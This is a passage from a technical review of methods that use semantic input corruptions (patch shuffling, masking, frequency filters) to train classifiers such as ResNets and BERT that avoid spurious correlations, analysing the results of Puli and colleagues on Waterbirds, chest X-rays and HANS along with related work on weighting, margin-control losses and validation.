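If the corruption removes all information about the label, the biased model assigns each label a probability of 0.5. Every weight is then 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, the data stay 90% matched, and NuRD reduces to ERM. DFL and PoE also reduce to ERM, since the biased model treats all examples alike. JTT is less safe because it repeats the examples that the first model gets wrong. If that model always predicted "landbird", JTT would repeat every waterbird 100 times. Puli and colleagues suggest including the uncorrupted input among the options compared in JTT's validation, so that ordinary JTT remains a fallback.

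### Weights can lose their effect during training

Even with perfect weights, a large network may end up much the same as if it had trained without them. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights influence deep networks early in training, but that their influence fades as training continues if the network can separate the classes in its training data. Once the network classifies every example correctly, further training can push all the losses towards zero, where multiplying a loss by five makes little difference. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the effect, as did batch normalization, but dropout did not.

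*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) shows the timing in a small experiment with four kinds of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with only 10. Ordinary training separated the common digits from each other by step 40 but took until step 183 to separate the rare ones. With weights, the network learned all the distinctions at a similar rate, by about step 70. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training end in the same place, so the weights help only if training stops early. The imbalance here is between labels rather than backgrounds, but the unmatched birds are a small group in much the same position.

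*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that, even in a very simple setting, no learning rule that fits its training data perfectly can satisfy the invariance conditions that nuisance-removal methods aim for. The appendix of *Nuisances via Negativa* acknowledges that overfitting can undermine all four methods, and its remedies are regularization and validation data. JTT on Waterbirds, for instance, uses a weight decay of 1.0, a strong penalty on large parameters. The appendix also mentions discarding surplus matched examples instead of weighting the unmatched ones, though this shrinks the dataset.

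The loss function may also be why the weights lose their effect. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, attributes this to losses such as cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which fall off exponentially as a prediction becomes more confident. Losses that fall off more slowly restored the weights' effect and improved test accuracy by up to 9% over weighted cross-entropy.

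### Changing the loss instead

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with *Nuisances via Negativa*, takes the argument about the loss further. It studies perception tasks, where the semantics determine the label completely. A person who can see the bird doesn't need the background, and a model could reach zero loss from the bird alone. ERM models still rely on the background, so the reason can't be that it adds information about the label.

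They reproduced the problem with a linear model. The label y is 1 or −1, and the input contains y itself, a nuisance multiplied by 10, and 298 noise values. The nuisance equals the label 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time in the test data. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly but fewer than 40% of the test examples.

The reason is that gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the model with the smallest parameters that gives every example a margin of at least 1. An example's margin is the model's output multiplied by the true label, so it is large when the model is confidently right. Because the nuisance is a large number, a small parameter on it is enough to give most examples this margin. The model then fits the remaining 10% by memorizing their noise. Puli and colleagues prove that if the nuisance is large enough, the exceptions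 are few enough and the noise has enough dimensions, this solution depends more on the nuisance than on the true feature. This can happen even when the model has fewer parameters than there are training examples.

In that last situation, a linear model that has the same margin on every example must use the true feature alone. They therefore propose four losses, under the name MARG-CTRL (margin control), that stop rewarding large margins. The simplest adds a penalty on the size of the output f(x), which earlier researchers had introduced as spectral decoupling:

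loss = log(1 + e^(−y f(x))) + λ × f(x)²

Models trained with the four losses had worst-group accuracies between 75.9% and 80.5% on Waterbirds, compared with 70.8% for ERM and 71.7% for ordinary JTT. They also beat both methods on two other datasets, hair colour in celebrity photographs and toxicity in online comments, when no nuisance labels were available even for validation. Training took as long as it did with ERM, about a minute per pass on Waterbirds, while JTT averaged about six minutes.

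The results are averages over only two runs, and the comparison with JTT is weaker than it looks. With the settings that Liu and colleagues recommend, *Nuisances via Negativa* reports 86.5% for ordinary JTT on Waterbirds, higher than any of the new losses. Weight decay may explain much of the difference. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* says that another two-stage method needs unusually strong weight decay to reach its published accuracy on this dataset, and JTT's recommended setting is just as strong. Neither JTT run used corrupted inputs, so the comparison doesn't show how the new losses would perform against the corruption-based version.

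The paper concludes that a better loss can replace two-stage methods in perception tasks. This is consistent with the proof that inputs and labels alone aren't enough, because the conclusion relies on the extra knowledge that some feature determines the label perfectly while the nuisance doesn't. In the proof, the semantic feature and the nuisance each matched the label 90% of the time, and no loss function could have told them apart. When the semantic features don't fully determine the label, as in the digit task, where shape is right only 75% of the time, the nuisance improves predictions on the training data, and the case for equal margins no longer holds.

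Corruption and margin control therefore address separate causes of the same failure. The biased model shifts weight towards examples whose nuisance is misleading, and a loss that controls margins can keep the main model from fitting those examples by memorizing noise. Weighting alone does not fix the memorization because, as Puli and colleagues point out, it leads to the same maximum-margin solution as plain ERM. One could combine the two methods by using a corrupted-input model for the weights and a margin-controlling loss for the main model.

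## What the experiments show

Puli and colleagues tested each method on tasks from the paper that introduced it. They compared the corruption-based version with ERM and with the method's original form. For images, they also replaced the corruption with either random cropping, which keeps a random part of the image, or Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every pixel. Both are common transformations that don't target semantics. The main models were ResNets for images and BERT, a pretrained language model, for text. These models are now old, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores.

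### NuRD on birds and hearts

In the Waterbirds test, as in the NuRD paper, the background matches the bird in 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. The known-nuisance version of NuRD gets a background label for each of the 3,020 training images.

The X-ray test also keeps its earlier design, in which MIMIC and CheXpert swap roles between training and test data, but the task is now to detect cardiomegaly. The known-nuisance version is given the collection each image came from. Puli and colleagues dropped pneumonia because even known-nuisance models detect it poorly. That is reasonable, since matching a reference method that barely works would prove little. But cardiomegaly also suits the corruptions unusually well, because the heart is a large shape in a predictable place.

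The table gives average test accuracy over ten runs. The shares of the gap closed are calculated from these accuracies, and a few differ slightly from the percentages printed in the paper.

| Biased model's input | Waterbirds | Gap closed | Cardiomegaly | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 68.0% | 0% | 65.3% | 0% |
| Shuffled patches | 86.9% | 98% | 77.0% | 71% |
| Masked centre | 86.9% | 98% | 78.7% | 82% |
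| Frequency filter | 83.5% | 81% | 76.0% | 65% |
| Intensity filter | 86.9% | 98% | 71.0% | 35% |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0% | 73% | 69.0% | 23% |
| Random crop | 73.7% | 30% | 59.9% | below ERM |
| True nuisance | 87.2% | 100% | 81.7% | 100% |

On Waterbirds, three of the four corruptions come within 0.3 points of the known-nuisance version, which is less than the standard error of any of these averages. Labelling the backgrounds therefore brought no measurable benefit. On the X-rays, the best corruption scores 3 points below the known-nuisance version, possibly because a hospital label is exact, while a network has to infer the hospital from whatever traces the corruption leaves.

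The masked-centre experiment on Waterbirds nearly repeats the original NuRD experiment, which hid the same central 196 pixels, but drops the distillation penalty. Its accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 83% in the original. The two experiments split the data differently, so the higher accuracy doesn't show that the penalty was harmful, but there is no sign that these tasks needed it.

Accuracy depends on mask size as the theory predicts. On X-rays, it falls from 78.7% with the largest mask to 73.6% with the smallest, a 112-pixel square that leaves part of the heart visible.

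Puli and colleagues also tried masking on images with several nuisances at once. Each image has a handwritten digit in the middle, surrounded by coloured patches. The digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time. In training, each patch has a 90% chance of taking a colour determined by the central image. In testing, the colours are random. ERM scored 51.7%, barely better than guessing. NuRD scored 71.1% when the mask covered exactly the digit and 70.3% when it was twice as wide, both close to the 75% possible from the digit's shape alone.

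### JTT on two versions of Waterbirds

The JTT experiments use the original Waterbirds data, in which 95% of the training images have matching backgrounds and the test backgrounds are unrelated to the birds. Puli and colleagues also made a version in which the background predicts the label only 75% of the time. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| First model's input | Original data | Weaker correlation |
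|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 72.0% | 76.1% |
| Ordinary images (plain JTT) | 86.5% | 78.6% |
| Shuffled patches | 89.0% | 84.6% |
| Masked centre | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Frequency filter | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| Intensity filter | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| Random crop | 75.0% | 76.2% |

On the original data, corruptions add between 0.5 and 2.5 points. These results have no error bars, and according to the paper's appendix, even the order of the training batches can affect JTT, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

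With the weaker correlation, the gains are 4.4 to 6.6 points. The background predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, while a model that uses the bird can be more than 85% accurate in every group. Plain JTT's first model is therefore likely to use the bird, so its mistakes are less reliable for identifying birds on the wrong background. This comparison is also fairer than the first one, because Puli and colleagues tuned both versions of JTT over the same range of settings. It is the paper's best evidence that knowing the semantics can be more useful than assuming that ERM relies on the nuisance.

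The corruption still has to suit the images. On the original data, all four patch sizes beat plain JTT, with scores between 88.9% and 89.3%. But three of the four frequency filters, three of the four intensity filters and the smallest mask did worse than plain JTT. The harshest intensity filter, which removed everything above a threshold of 0.1, scored 69.1%, below even ERM.

At three of the four strengths of Gaussian noise, worst-group accuracy was 0%, so the main model misclassified every image in at least one group. This was probably because the noise left the first model almost nothing to use, so JTT repeated nearly all the images of one class.

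### Shuffled sentences

For language inference, the researchers trained BERT with PoE and DFL on the 392,000 sentence pairs in MNLI and tested it on HANS, which contains pairs that mislead a model that treats shared words as a sign of entailment. HANS targets three nuisances: a hypothesis made up of words from the premise, one that repeats a continuous stretch of the premise, and one that repeats a complete grammatical unit from it. The researchers gave the known-nuisance versions these three features.

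The table also includes two other test sets. Adversarial NLI has three rounds of difficult examples, and the table shows results for the first. The counterfactual data contain sentence pairs in which people revised either the premise or the hypothesis. All figures are averages over four runs.

| Method and biased model's input | HANS | Adversarial NLI, round 1 | Counterfactual data |
|---|---|---|---|
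| ERM | 63.6% | 23.1% | 68.8% |
| PoE, known nuisances | 66.3% | 23.5% | 68.8% |
| PoE, shuffled (n = 3) | 66.7% | 24.8% | 68.4% |
| PoE, premise masked | 64.5% | 23.6% | 68.6% |
| DFL, known nuisances | 69.3% | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| DFL, shuffled (n = 3) | 68.4% | 24.9% | 65.5% |
| DFL, premise masked | 65.2% | 22.3% | 69.3% |

On HANS, DFL with shuffling closes 84% of the gap. PoE with shuffling scores 0.4 points higher than the known-nuisance version, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. The known-nuisance scores also come from the earlier paper by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues rather than from new runs.

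Shuffling disrupts word order, which two of the three nuisances in HANS depend on. It may still work because a hypothesis that repeats a stretch of the premise shares all its words with the premise, and shuffling keeps those words. Premise masking, which removes the overlap, closes only 33% of the gap for PoE and 28% for DFL, as Puli and colleagues expected.

The gains on Adversarial NLI are small, at most 1.8 points in any round. They are statistically significant for PoE in rounds 1 and 2 and for DFL in round 1. Every model scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels, so none of them is robust on this test.

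On the counterfactual data, DFL with shuffling scores 3.3 points lower than ERM. The paper's summary of this table says the methods perform about as well as or better than a model trained directly on counterfactual data, which scored 66.2%. That is accurate but omits the loss relative to ERM. Shuffled three-word phrases still carry considerable meaning, and the main model may have learned to avoid some of it along with the nuisances. PoE used the same shuffled sentences and lost only 0.4 points, so the loss also depends on how strongly a method corrects.

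In JTT's language test, the nuisance is whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. Worst-group accuracy was 67.9% for ERM, 71.3% for plain JTT, 72.1% with premise masking and 74.3% with fully shuffled words. Liu and colleagues had reported 72.6% for plain JTT, but Puli and colleagues could not reproduce that score with the same settings. Premise masking does not beat that score, and shuffling beats it by 1.7 points instead of 3. The corrupted versions also trained their first model for two or three passes through the data, whichever did better in validation, while plain JTT used two.

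All versions of JTT had lower average accuracy than ERM. ERM reached 82.4%, while plain JTT and the versions with premise masking and fully shuffled words reached between 79.1% and 79.9%.

### Whether the corruption is what helps

Two checks on Waterbirds test whether the improvement really comes from removing the semantics. The first uses the shuffled photographs with unrelated backgrounds, where only the semantics can predict the label. These are the results for all patch sizes:

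| Patch width in pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 86% |
| 112 | 76% |
| 56 | 73% |
| 28 | 64% |
| 14 | 58% |
| 7 | 57% |

On the usual training data, where the background predicts the label, biased models with 14-pixel or 7-pixel patches were at least 85% accurate. Models using the bird alone are only 57% or 58% accurate, so most of the biased models' accuracy must come from the background.

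In the second check, NuRD's biased model trained on intact photographs. The main model's accuracy was below 70%, compared with 86.9% when the biased model trained on photographs corrupted using 14-pixel patches. Both runs used the same network and weighting formula, so the corruption accounts for the difference.

Gaussian noise closes 73% of the gap on Waterbirds, even though choosing it requires no knowledge of birds. The main results list 82.0% for the strongest noise, but the appendix lists 83.9%, and the higher figure would put it level with frequency filtering.

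Puli and colleagues explain that noise damages the bird more than the background. The bird occupies a few adjacent patches, while water or land appears in nearly all of them, so a network can recover the background by averaging over many noisy patches. If this is right, strong noise is itself a semantic corruption on Waterbirds, which fits the theory. But they offered the explanation after seeing the result, and the explanation also makes success on Waterbirds weak evidence for the value of choosing a corruption carefully. The X-rays are a harder test, where noise closes only 23% of the gap.

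Intensity filtering's results can depend heavily on the threshold. On the X-rays, it scored 71.0% with a threshold of 0.1 but 62.0% with 0.3 and 57.1% with 0.4, both below ERM's 65.3%. For JTT on Waterbirds, the order was reversed, with 0.4 best and 0.1 worst.

### Choosing the settings

None of the corruption-based versions used nuisance labels in training, but each still required choosing a patch size, mask width or threshold. An ordinary validation set is a poor guide for that choice because it contains the same spurious correlation as the training data, so models that rely on that correlation score well.

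JTT avoids this problem by using nuisance labels on its validation data. For Waterbirds, the researchers used a background label for each of 1,199 validation images to choose the corruption and to decide when to stop training. Plain JTT needs these labels too, so the comparison is fair, but a user who can't identify the nuisance can't produce them.

For PoE and DFL, Puli and colleagues used 1,000 examples from the HANS training set to choose the length of the shuffled phrases. These examples don't overlap with the test set, but they were designed around the same nuisances. The choice of length had little effect on PoE, which scored between 65.7% and 66.7% at all four lengths. DFL varied more, from 65.0% to 68.5%, but it beat ERM at every length.

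NuRD's validation set is harder to assess. Puli and colleagues weighted it so that nuisance and label were independent, and chose the settings with the best average accuracy over ten runs. For this procedure, they refer to the NuRD paper, where Puli and colleagues held out part of the training data and weighted it with NuRD's first step. That step used the nuisance in the NuRD paper, but "Nuisances via Negativa" doesn't specify whether the validation weights in the corruption experiments came from the true nuisance or from the corrupted input.

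If the validation weights came from the true nuisance, the method needed nuisance labels for validation. If they came from the corrupted input, each corruption determined the weights used to evaluate it. With a corruption that removed the background, birds would still match their backgrounds in 90% of the validation set, and a model that relied on the background would score well. In the original Waterbirds experiment, ERM scored 91% on held-out training data, while NuRD scored 81% on the reweighted version, so selection by accuracy could easily have favoured the useless corruption.

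The chosen settings suggest, though only circumstantially, that the weights came from the true nuisance. NuRD used four corruptions on each of two tasks. In seven of these eight cases, the chosen setting was also the best on the test data, and in the eighth it was 0.3 points behind the best. Weights from the corrupted inputs would probably not have led to such good choices.

The 2022 version of the paper relied more directly on the test distribution, using 200 samples from it to choose patch and mask sizes for the image tasks. A user preparing for an unknown setting would not have those samples. The published version no longer does this, and NuRD's results are barely worse. On the X-rays, masking closed 77% of the gap in the earlier version and 82% in the later one, while patch shuffling fell from 79% to 71%.

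Puli and colleagues respond to the validation problem by noting that the methods already need a validation scheme for their other settings, and the same scheme can choose the corruption. Keeping the uncorrupted version among the candidates provides a fallback, but its reliability depends on the validation data. They also report that the exact setting of each corruption matters little, except with intensity filtering.

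The full results mostly support the second point for NuRD. A random choice among the four mask sizes would average 86.5% on Waterbirds and 77% on the X-rays, closing 96% and 71% of the gaps. For patch sizes, the averages are 85% and 76%, or 88% and 63% of the gaps. A random intensity threshold would average 64.5% on the X-rays, slightly worse than ERM. So masking and patch shuffling could work without careful tuning on these tasks, if the user had already chosen one of those two methods.

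### A later comparison under harder conditions

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compares five ways of correcting image classifiers that rely on spurious correlations. It does not include JTT or semantic corruptions, but it is relevant to the tuning problem. The experiments were meant to resemble medical diagnosis, with very little data and an extremely strong spurious correlation that was also present in the validation set.

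Two of the methods adjust the influence of different groups of examples, as NuRD and JTT do. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and Deep Feature Reweighting retrains a network's last layer on a small balanced dataset. The other three methods, which use explanations of a model's decisions, generally did better. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It changes images just enough to flip the model's decision, then adds such examples to the training data. The comparison may be somewhat unfavourable to Group DRO, which researchers normally apply while first training a model. Delzer and Bender applied it afterwards, to an already biased model, so that all the methods had the same starting point.

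Every method except Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation needed group labels. Delzer and Bender ran these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from an automated tool, which clusters heat maps of the pixels that influenced each decision. The tool struggled when features were complex or when one group was very small. Training with a semantic corruption would not require group labels, though JTT would still need them for validation.

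They also found that tuning became unreliable because the validation sets had so few examples from the smallest groups. They criticize earlier evaluations, including the one in the paper that introduced JTT, for using validation data with many such examples, which makes a method look more practical than it is. The JTT experiments in *Nuisances via Negativa* use the same favourable setup.

NuRD's validation data are closer to what Delzer and Bender recommend, but they provide little evidence for choosing a patch size or mask width. Only about 76 of the 756 images in the Waterbirds validation set have mismatched backgrounds, and after ideal weighting those 76 count for half of the score. For a model that is 80% accurate, the standard error of that score is about 2.4 points, larger than most of the differences between adjacent settings.
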